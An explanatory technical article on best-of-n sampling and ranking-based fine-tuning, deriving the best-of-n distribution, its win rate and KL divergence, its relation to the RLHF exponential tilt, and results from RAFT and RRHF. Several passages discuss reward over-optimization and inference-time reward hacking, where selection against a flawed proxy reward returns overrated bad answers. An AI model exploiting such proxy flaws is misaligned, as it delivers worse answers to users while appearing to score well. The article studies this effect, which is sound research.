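# Best-of-n sampling and ranking-based fine-tuning: what training approximates and what selection costs at inference

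## Best-of-n sampling, reward models and ranking losses

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without changing the model. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the top score. With n = 128, the method is called best-of-128. It is probably the simplest technique for alignment, which here means bringing a model's output closer to what people want. Most other techniques adjust the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so that a single answer is better. Several of these training methods learn from answers ranked by preference, and best-of-n is often the baseline for judging them.

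### Responses and the reference model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, usually written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities. All possible responses and their probabilities make up the response distribution for that prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Best-of-n needs a temperature above zero, because at zero the software always takes the most likely token and all n samples would be identical.

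After pretraining on a large body of text, a language model mostly just continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers address this with several further stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers teaches the model to respond to a request, and preference fine-tuning then shapes style and subtler qualities that people like but find hard to specify. A newer stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference fine-tuning, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. Best-of-n draws its samples from π_ref, and researchers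 measure change relative to it.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

Writing an ideal answer is slow, and for qualities such as tone there may be no single ideal. Choosing between two answers is much easier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on 21 language models, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model's answer, "Jacob Zuma", was rejected. Another's, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, was preferred. A prompt with a preferred and a rejected response is called a preference pair.

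People disagree about such choices, even careful people with clear instructions. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, checked their hired labelers on pairs of summaries, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. It makes sense, then, to model a preference as a probability. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

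P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a two-point gap 88%, and a three-point gap 95%. Because only gaps matter, adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities, and preference data cannot determine the zero point of the scale. The zero point can also differ between prompts, so an answer that scores 1.9 on one question isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 1.2 on another. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

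A reward model is a network trained to estimate these scores. Developers usually take a copy of the language model, remove its last layer and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. For each preference pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the network scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is 0.20. Swapping the scores raises the loss to 1.70 and produces a much larger correction to the weights. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

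The loss uses only which answer the labeler preferred, not how much better it was, which makes it a ranking loss. The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea from pairs to longer rankings. A ranking loss can also train the language model itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that does this by using the language model's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores, so no separate reward model is needed.

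Even a well-fitted reward model outputs only a proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward, which is the quality people care about. The two can differ in mundane ways. In the summarization project, when an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time because it was biased toward longer summaries. Optimizing hard against a flawed proxy can lower true quality while the score still rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures this effect, which is called reward over-optimization.

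### The procedure

With a reference model and a reward model in hand, best-of-n takes three steps:

1. Draw n responses to the prompt, independently, from the reference model.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the rest.

Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float on water?" and n is 4. The answers and scores here are made up.

| Sampled answer | Score |
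|---|---|
| Ice is lighter than water. | 0.3 |
| Ice floats because it is cold. | −0.8 |
| Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it. | 1.9 |
| Frozen water is less dense than liquid water. | 1.1 |

The user gets the third answer. An answer drawn at random from these four would score about 0.6 on average. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the scores are accurate, a judge would prefer the third answer to the runner-up 69% of the time and to the weakest answer 94% of the time. Any change that keeps the four scores in the same order, such as doubling them all, would not affect the selection.

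Best-of-n sampling leaves the reference model's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers the user receives, so that weak answers rarely appear and strong ones appear more often. The exact formula for this distribution depends only on n and each answer's rank among the reference model's possible answers. The method can only return answers that the reference model could have written by itself, and it requires n generations and n scorings for every answer served.

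The terminology is inconsistent. OpenAI's early papers call best-of-n sampling "rejection sampling", and "reranking" is another common name. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" only for a training method that generates answers, scores them and fine-tunes the model on the selected ones.

### Training against the same reward model

The main alternative is to spend the effort once, in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the weights so that the model's ordinary, single answers score well. Its objective, averaged over prompts, is to find the model π that maximizes

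E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π(·|x)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its weight. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The problem has an exact solution, the exponential tilt, which multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This can't be computed directly for a language model, because the rescaling involves a sum over every possible response. Developers instead approximate it, traditionally with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and adjusts the weights in small steps. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter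 summarization model took about 320 GPU-days, after which each summary needed only one sample.

### KL divergence and win rate

Comparing the two routes takes one measure of how far a model has moved and another of how much better it has become.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the aligned model has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses drawn from the aligned model, of the natural logarithm of each response's probability under the aligned model divided by its probability under the reference model. The result is in nats, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. If a procedure keeps drawing answers until one falls in the top quarter by score, every answer that can still appear becomes four times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this kind of filter to explain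 why KL divergence can serve as a measure of how much optimization has been applied. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for wanting it small, which is that a model that has moved little has probably kept most of its abilities. KL divergence does not measure whether the model's answers have become better or worse.

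Win rate measures the improvement. It is the probability that a judge prefers one model's response to another's, or to a fixed comparison answer such as a summary written by a person. Ties commonly count as half a win, so 50% means parity. The judge may be a human or, to save money, another language model; Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 and checked its verdicts against human ones. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate against some chosen opponent is the only evaluation that preference data alone can support. Average reward gives equivalent information only if the Bradley-Terry model is true, and human preferences need not follow that model.

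A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent, and it can rise because of features unrelated to the skill being measured. In the summarization work, controlling for length reduced the trained models' advantage over human-written summaries by about five percentage points. Researchers therefore tend to plot win rate or reward against KL divergence and prefer the method that gains more at the same divergence.

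### Summaries and web answers

Best-of-n was first used in alignment research as a secondary tool. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained their main models to summarize Reddit posts with PPO, and described best-of-n in an appendix as a "simple alternative to reinforcement learning". They used it with n between 8 and 512 to produce better summaries for labelers to compare, and trained later reward models on those comparisons. They also used it to test scoring methods, with n as high as 2048. They selected summaries either by reward model or by ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts overlap with a reference text, and had people judge the selected summaries. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries at a smaller n and a much lower level of quality.

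The paper plots the gain from larger n but doesn't summarize it in a single number. Its comparison with reinforcement learning is more informative, though the paper reports it only briefly and without the data. At the same average reward, people judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, but PPO had moved farther from the starting model. The paper gives a KL divergence of 5.2 nats for best-of-512, compared with 14 and 18 for its two final PPO models.

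A year later, best-of-n was the main method in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web through a text browser and write answers, with references, to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model first learned by imitating human demonstrations. The researchers then tried to raise its reward with PPO and with best-of-n, setting n to 4, 16 or 64. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the same imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO version's answer 58% of the time. If one Bradley-Terry gap held for every question, those rates would correspond to about 0.75 and 0.32 points of reward. Doubling the number of parameters added roughly 0.09 points in the same project. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators'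 own answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

Unequal amounts of searching confounded this comparison of selection and training. Each of the 64 attempts was a separate browsing session, so the selected answer drew on far more searching than the PPO model could do in one try. The reward model was also trained mostly on outputs from imitation-trained and best-of-n models, which may have made it more reliable on those than on PPO's. Nakano and colleagues raised both possible explanations. They also found that running best-of-n on top of the PPO model added little over best-of-n alone.

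In WebGPT, n was chosen for compute efficiency. With a given amount of computation per answer, a developer can run a larger model once or a smaller one several times. Nakano and colleagues found that some repeated sampling was usually efficient but a great deal of it was not. The efficient settings were best-of-4 for the 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for the 13-billion-parameter model and best-of-64 for the largest. OpenAI later noted that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost in human preference.

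Results like these raise the questions of what a method that trains on ranked answers approximates, and when drawing n samples at inference is worth the extra compute. A model trained on rankings might have a response distribution that resembles the best-of-n distribution, the exponential tilt or neither, and a good win rate does not settle which. Rafailov and colleagues judged best-of-n impractical for serving users even at moderate n, but still chose best-of-128 as a baseline for DPO because it performed so well. A developer who can train a model to get most of that gain from a single sample has little reason to generate 128.

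## The distribution that best-of-n samples from

The mathematics of best-of-n is simpler with ranks than with scores. For a given prompt, the reward quantile Q(y) of a response y is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. A response with Q(y) = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the reference model's responses. Best-of-n only compares scores, so choosing the highest quantile is equivalent to choosing the highest reward. The formulas below omit the prompt x, which is fixed.

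### The density

Suppose first that each possible response has a negligible probability under the reference model and that no two responses share a score. The quantile of a random response is then uniform between 0 and 1, because a response falls in the bottom 30% exactly 30% of the time. Best-of-n therefore amounts to drawing n uniform numbers and keeping the largest.

1. The largest of n numbers is at most u only if all n are. Each is at most u with probability u, and the draws are independent, so the probability is uⁿ.
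2. Differentiating uⁿ gives the density of the largest number, n·uⁿ⁻¹.
3. A single draw has density 1 at every u. Selection therefore multiplies the density of responses at quantile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹.

Applying that factor to each response gives the best-of-n distribution:

π_n(y) = n · Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · π_ref(y)

With n = 4, a response at the very top becomes four times as likely, the median response half as likely (4 × 0.5³), and a response at the 10% quantile 0.004 times as likely. No response can become more than n times as likely. The factor by which the probability changes equals 1 at the quantile u = n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.63 for n = 4 and 0.96 for n = 128. Best-of-128 therefore raises the probability of only the top 3.7% of responses and lowers that of all the others.

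### The exact form for separate responses

A real language model produces separate pieces of text, some of which may be quite probable. Beirami and colleagues derived the exact distribution for this case. Imagine the responses laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, from worst to best, each taking up a length equal to its probability. The interval for y runs from Q⁻(y), the share of responses that score strictly lower, up to Q(y). Drawing a response from the model is like dropping a uniform random point on the line, and best-of-n returns y when the rightmost of n points lands in y's interval. This happens with probability

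π_n(y) = Q(y)ⁿ − Q⁻(y)ⁿ

The formula holds only if all scores differ or a fixed rule orders ties. For example, if a model has three possible responses with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best, best-of-4 changes these to 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008, 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.648 and 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344. The best response becomes 3.4 times as likely, less than the factor of 4 in the density, because some batches contain it more than once and the extra copies don't increase its chance of being selected.

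In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) wrote the same distribution as π_ref(y) · Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ times a correction for repeated responses. The correction is 1 for the worst response and never exceeds n. It is almost exactly n for good responses that are individually improbable, so for them the product is close to the density n · π_ref(y) · Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹.

### Win rate and KL divergence

Suppose a judge ranks responses by the same scores that best-of-n uses. The judge then prefers y to a random response from the reference model with probability Q(y), so the win rate of any method against the reference model is the average quantile of its responses. For best-of-n this is

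∫₀¹ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = n / (n + 1)

A counting argument gives the same answer. Suppose we draw n + 1 responses from the reference model, give n to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent. The opponent wins only if it is the best of all n + 1, which has probability 1/(n + 1).

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹, taken over selected responses. That is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is −1/n, so

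KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Win rate against the reference model | KL divergence (nats) | Share of responses that become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 37.0% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 25.7% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 16.9% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 6.4% |
| 128 | 99.2% | 3.86 | 3.7% |

Going from 4 samples to 8 adds almost nine points of win rate, while going from 64 to 128 adds only about 0.76 points and still doubles the compute for every answer. The win rate is close to its maximum by then, although average reward can keep rising if the scores have a long upper tail.

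KL divergence also grows slowly with n, by roughly 0.69 nats per doubling once n is large. In OpenAI's summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. OpenAI pointed out that best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

For several years, alignment papers used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. The figure of 5.2 nats for best-of-512 in the early summarization work comes from this formula. OpenAI's derivation assumes that no single response has a positive probability. Every language model violates this assumption to some degree, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence.

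Their simplest example has two possible responses, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the good response approaches 1, twice its original value, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 4 it is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 128 it is 0.69, while the formula gives 3.86. The win rate also levels off, approaching 75%, because half the time the opponent also gives the good response and the two tie.

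The same thing happens whenever the best response has a substantial probability p. Once n is large enough that the samples almost always include that response, further samples change almost nothing, and the KL divergence levels off at log(1/p) while the formula keeps rising. The win rate levels off at 1 − p/2. If a model already gives the best answer to a factual question 90% of the time, its win rate can't exceed 55%, however large n is.

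*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof that makes the reason clearer. The formula is the exact KL divergence between the distribution of the largest of n continuous random numbers and that of a single one. (Mroueh used exponential random numbers, but uniform ones give the same value.) Turning those numbers into responses maps many of them to the same text, and merging outcomes can reduce a KL divergence but never increase it. The formula equals the KL divergence for responses if the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution and each score identifies one response. The proof also covers reward models that give different responses the same score, under a condition on how responses and scores relate.

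The size of the formula's error depends on the prompt. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. With n = 128 and δ of one in ten million, the error is at most about 0.003 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition. For example, a 100-token answer whose tokens each had probability 1/2 would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Short answers often don't meet it, and when Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B IT, an open Google model, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was clearly too high even at n of about 20.

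They also proposed an estimate that accounts for the reference model's probability for the selected response. The estimate stays close to the formula when that probability is tiny and levels off when the probability is large. They conjectured that its average never falls below the true KL divergence, and the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. Older curves of win rate against KL divergence that use the formula overstate the divergence of best-of-n, so its real trade-off is at least as good as the published one.

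### The best win rate for a given KL divergence

Best-of-n and RLHF look like different kinds of procedure, one a filter and the other a training run. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, placed them in a single class. Each produces a reweighted reference model,

π(y) ∝ f(r(y)) · π_ref(y)

where f never decreases as the reward rises and may differ from prompt to prompt. For best-of-n the weight f is Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹. For the exponential tilt, the optimum of RLHF, it is exp(r(y)/β). Comparing the two methods then comes down to comparing two curves, and it makes sense to ask which curve would be best.

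Gui and colleagues chose win rate against the reference model as the goal, for a fixed KL divergence. Win rate is the average of Q(y), so this is the RLHF problem with the quantile Q in place of the reward. The solution has the usual exponential form, with weight exp(c·Q(y)), where a larger c allows a larger KL divergence. For continuous rewards its two properties are

win rate = [(c − 1)eᶜ + 1] / [c(eᶜ − 1)]

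KL = [(c − 1)eᶜ + 1] / (eᶜ − 1) − log[(eᶜ − 1)/c]

Best-of-n comes within one percentage point of this optimum at every n. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n has a win rate of 66.7% and the optimum at the same 0.19 nats has 67.6%. At n = 4 the win rates are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at n = 128 the difference is too small to matter. The gap is small because the two distributions have similar weights. Best-of-n's weight can be written as exp((n − 1)·log Q), and log Q is almost the same as Q − 1 near the top of the range, where a large n puts nearly all the probability. Both weights are therefore close to exponential in Q there.

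Randomizing the number of samples nearly closes the small remaining gap. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proposed drawing this number for each prompt as one plus a Poisson random number with mean μ. Averaging the best-of-n densities over the number of samples gives a density of (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)) at quantile u. When the resulting distribution has the same average quantile as the optimum, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher.

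This is optimality per nat of KL divergence and doesn't account for the number of samples. The earlier filter, which accepts only top-quarter responses, has a KL divergence of 1.39 nats, takes four draws on average and wins 87.5% of the time. Best-of-10 has almost the same KL divergence, 1.40 nats, and a higher win rate of 90.9%. But best-of-4, which also takes four draws, wins only 80% of the time. Beirami and colleagues concluded that, in general, filtering by a threshold raises reward more for a given amount of computation, while best-of-n raises it more for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Unlike best-of-n, the filter needs a suitable threshold for each prompt.

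### Best-of-n as an RLHF solution

Best-of-n is also the exact solution of an RLHF problem, though with an unusual reward. Set the reward to log Q(y) and β to 1/(n − 1). The exponential tilt then has weight

exp(log Q(y) / β) = exp((n − 1)·log Q(y)) = Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the best-of-n weight. Sessa and colleagues derived this identity as the basis for BOND, a method that trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution. For separate responses the reward needs one more term, to account for repeated samples, which lies between 0 and log n/(n − 1).

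The identity means that n also sets β, the strength of the KL penalty. With n = 2, β is 1, and with n = 128 it is 1/127, a very weak penalty. These values apply only to log-quantile rewards, so they aren't comparable with the β of an ordinary RLHF run.

The log-quantile reward is steep near zero and flatter near one, so moving a response from the 1% quantile to the 2% quantile increases the reward as much as moving it from the median to the top. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad answers than to separate good ones from excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile reward is harder to exploit than a raw score, both for this reason and because it depends only on ranks.

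| Distribution | Weight on each response | Reward in the matching RLHF problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ | log Q(y), with β = 1/(n − 1) |
| Highest win rate at a given KL | exp(c·Q(y)) | Q(y), with β = 1/c |
| Exponential tilt in standard RLHF | exp(r(y)/β) | r(y) |

### How far best-of-n is from the exponential tilt

The first two distributions in the table depend only on ranks, while the third depends on the size of the scores. Suppose the model could give only the four answers about floating ice from the previous section, with scores of −0.8, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.9, each with probability 1/4. Best-of-4 would return the best answer 68% of the time, and the exponential tilt with β = 1 would return it 58% of the time. Doubling all the scores leaves best-of-4 unchanged but raises the tilt's figure to 80%. A response with a very high score can therefore take most of the probability under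 the tilt, whereas best-of-n never multiplies a response's probability by more than n.

The exponential tilt gives the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, so best-of-n can at most equal it. Mroueh showed that if the reference model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average reward by more than σ·√(2·KL). The tilt reaches this limit when the scores are exactly normal. For normal scores, the limit at the KL divergence of best-of-4 is 1.13 standard deviations, and best-of-4 gains 1.03. For best-of-128 the limit is 2.78, and the gain is about 2.59. In both cases best-of-n gets a little over nine tenths of the possible gain in average reward, while its win rate is closer to the optimum.

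*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a lemma that converts such shortfalls into distances between distributions. If a method's KL divergence from the reference model is no larger than the tilt's, and its average reward is within ε of the tilt's, then its KL divergence from the tilt is at most ε/β. For normally distributed scores, this puts best-of-n about 0.1 nats from the tilt at n = 4 and about 0.5 nats at n = 128. Applied to quantiles instead of scores, the lemma puts best-of-4 only 0.02 nats from the distribution with the highest win rate. Best-of-n is therefore always close to an exponential tilt of the quantile, but how close it is to the tilt that RLHF aims for depends on how the scores are spread.

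Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that, for continuous rewards without ties, best-of-n equals the exponential tilt if and only if the reward is already the log-quantile, up to a shift and a change of scale. Scores would then have a maximum, and their distances below it would follow an exponential distribution. There is no particular reason to expect a trained reward model's scores to follow this pattern. If there are instead d distinct, equally likely responses, the same reward leaves a small gap between the two distributions that shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

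Another approximation applies when scores look like a mixture of normal distributions, as Faria and Smith (2025) observed in samples from their base model in *Sample, Don't Search*. Under what they call strong assumptions, best-of-n is roughly an exponential tilt whose β shrinks as n grows. With a single normal component, their formula puts β at about 1.2 standard deviations for n = 4 and 0.4 for n = 128. Increasing n therefore moves the target distribution further from the reference model, as rerunning RLHF with a weaker KL penalty would, rather than bringing best-of-n closer to one fixed target.

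The main theorem of Yang and colleagues is the strongest claim that best-of-n and the exponential tilt are equivalent. They considered a simplified language model that draws each of m tokens independently, with a reward that adds up over tokens, and set n = exp(mδ) for a fixed δ. Both methods then have the same upper limit on KL divergence from the reference model, δ nats per token. As m grows, the KL divergence between the two methods' distributions, divided by m, goes to zero. This happens because nearly all long sequences selected by either method contain tokens in the same proportions, the ones that reach the required reward with the least departure from the reference model. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text, with rewards that add up over neighbouring contexts.

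The theorem supports best-of-n less than its wording suggests. It needs n to grow exponentially with response length, so at δ = 0.1 a response of 100 tokens already requires about 22,000 samples. Closeness per token also means little, because if n stays at 128 while responses get longer, the divergence per token between best-of-n and even the reference model goes to zero, since the total can't exceed log 128. Mroueh proved a bound for finite n that falls with 1/√n, but it contains a factor exponential in the reward range divided by the tilt's temperature, and that factor grows with the allowed KL divergence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also notes that best-of-n need not approximate the tilt at finite n.

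In the original paper's numerical results, best-of-n is closer to the tilt than the theory guarantees. With random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, Yang and colleagues found a KL divergence between the two of at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The exact case above may explain part of this agreement. Their reward is the logarithm of a probability, and if the random probabilities come from normalizing uniform random numbers, their logarithms are log-quantiles up to a constant. Scores from a real reward model could behave quite differently.

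### The reward has to be the true one

The optimality result assumes, as Gui and colleagues state, that the reward used for selection is the true reward. The 99.2% win rate of best-of-128 is according to the reward model used for selection, and human judges may disagree with it. In WebGPT, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, while the formula gives 98.5%.

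A flawed reward model is only one possible cause of that difference, because human choices are noisy. The formula n/(n + 1) treats the better answer as certain to win, however small its lead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the sampled answers were all of similar quality, even a perfect reward model's pick would win only slightly more than half of its comparisons.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) weakens the assumption by allowing the learned reward model to sometimes order two typical responses differently from the true reward. If such disagreements are rare and n is well chosen, best-of-n still achieves an optimal win rate. The guarantee does not apply to average true reward, and it fails if n is too large.

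As n grows, best-of-n becomes more likely to return a response that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly except for 1% that are bad but get the highest scores. It would order about 98% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-4 would return one of the bad responses 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴), and best-of-128 would return one 72% of the time.

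## Ranking six responses per prompt (RRHF, 2023)

The simplest way to train a model toward best-of-n is to run best-of-n on a set of prompts and fine-tune the model on the winners. This uses the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, but the example answers come from the model instead of a person. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a single answer from the trained model would follow the best-of-n distribution exactly, because this training minimizes the forward KL divergence to the distribution that supplies the examples.

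### Fine-tuning on the winner alone

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea repeatedly. Each round runs best-of-K sampling on 2,048 prompts and fine-tunes the model on the best response to each, and the next round samples from the updated model. If fine-tuning perfectly reproduced the best-of-K distribution every time, the gains would compound. With K = 8, the second round would reach the equivalent of best-of-64 sampling from the original model, and the third would reach best-of-512.

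In practice the gains were much smaller. Dong and colleagues started from a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on dialogues from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. The model's average reward was 0.772, which RAFT with K = 32 raised to 2.294, compared with 2.077 for PPO. But best-of-32 sampling from the starting model scored 3.43, so about ten rounds of training achieved only 57% of the gain that one perfect round would have given. With K = 8, the trained model scored 2.143 and best-of-8 sampling from the starting model scored 2.48, so training achieved about 80% of the gain. However, RAFT needs only one model in memory at a time, while PPO typically needs four, and RAFT took five to seven hours, compared with almost nine for the fastest PPO run.

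Meta used the same approach, which it calls rejection sampling, for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it was the only reinforcement method for the early versions, and Meta later followed it with PPO. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on the best of them. At first, each version trained only on samples from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta says that adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but it gives no figures. Lambert notes that developers have published little about how they choose prompts and reward models for this method, or at what stage of training they use it.

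Training only on winners with K = 32 discards 31 of every 32 responses and their reward scores, so nothing in the loss penalizes a bad answer. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect of discarding wrong answers on mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on its correct solutions raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%, almost the same as PPO's 52.5%. A refined version of this method reached 56.1%, against 56.3% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns from wrong solutions. The winners-only model improved faster at first, but its answers quickly became less varied and the GRPO model overtook it. However, in a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, including prompts on which every sampled answer was wrong made training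 noticeably worse, which suggests that a bad answer is most useful alongside a better answer to the same prompt.

### RRHF's scores and losses

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, kept the fine-tuning term for the winner and added a ranking loss over all the responses. The language model being trained gives each response yᵢ a score of its own, the average log-probability of its tokens:

pᵢ = (1/|yᵢ|) · Σₜ log π(yᵢ,ₜ | x, yᵢ,<ₜ)

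Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the response. A reward model, or a person, supplies a separate reward rᵢ. The ranking loss then covers every pair in which response i has a lower reward than response j:

L_rank = Σ max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ), summed over pairs with rᵢ < rⱼ

This is a hinge loss. A pair adds nothing if the model already scores the better response higher, and otherwise it adds the size of the error. The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the response with the highest reward:

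L_ft = −Σₜ log π(y_best,ₜ | x, y_best,<ₜ)

The total loss is L_rank + L_ft. Yuan and colleagues tried multiplying the ranking loss by 10 and by 100, and both gave worse results. They also left out a margin, a minimum lead that the better response must have, because the method worked without one and tuning the margin took time.

Three of the earlier answers to "Why does ice float on water?" illustrate the loss. Their rewards are unchanged, each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, and the log-probabilities are made up.

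| Answer | Reward | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it. | 1.9 | 17 | −27.2 | −1.6 |
| B. Frozen water is less dense than liquid water. | 1.1 | 9 | −10.8 | −1.2 |
| C. Ice is lighter than water. | 0.3 | 6 | −8.4 | −1.4 |

The model should score A highest but scores it lowest. The pair A and B adds −1.2 − (−1.6) = 0.4 to the ranking loss, and the pair A and C adds 0.2. The pair B and C adds nothing because B already scores higher than C, so L_rank is 0.6. L_ft is 27.2. The ranking loss pushes A's score up and the scores of B and C down.

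The two terms are on different scales because L_ft sums log-probabilities over tokens, while L_rank averages them. The fine-tuning term gives the log-probability of each token in A a weight of 1, and the ranking term gives it a weight of only 2/17. The ranking loss therefore contributes mainly by lowering the scores of B and C, which the fine-tuning term does not include.

If training raised A's average to −1.1 and left the others alone, the ranking loss would be zero. Yet A's total log-probability would be −18.7, against −8.4 for C, so the model would still be about 30,000 times as likely to write C word for word as A. This isn't necessarily a problem, since there are many more ways to phrase a long good answer than a short weak one. But it means the ranking loss orders per-token averages and doesn't specify any particular distribution over whole responses. Without the division by length,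 training would instead tend to lower the probability of short answers and raise that of long ones until their totals were in the right order.

### Results on helpful and harmless dialogue

The main experiments used Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the Anthropic dataset that Dong and colleagues used. Each prompt had six responses: four that Alpaca generated before training began, and the preferred and rejected responses from the dataset. A public reward model ranked them. Its rankings matched the dataset's preferences 68% of the time, and it also supplied the rewards for evaluation.

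| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Preferred responses in the dataset | −1.24 |
| Alpaca, no further training | −1.18 |
| Alpaca with PPO | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with best-of-4 | −0.97 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, top-p sampling | −0.96 |

Beam search builds several likely responses in parallel, and diverse beam search also penalizes responses for resembling one another. Top-p sampling draws tokens at random, as models usually do when generating text. With top-p samples, RRHF matched the reward of best-of-4 while generating one answer per prompt at inference instead of four. It also needed a simpler setup than PPO. Sampling took four to six hours and training took about as long, on eight GPUs.

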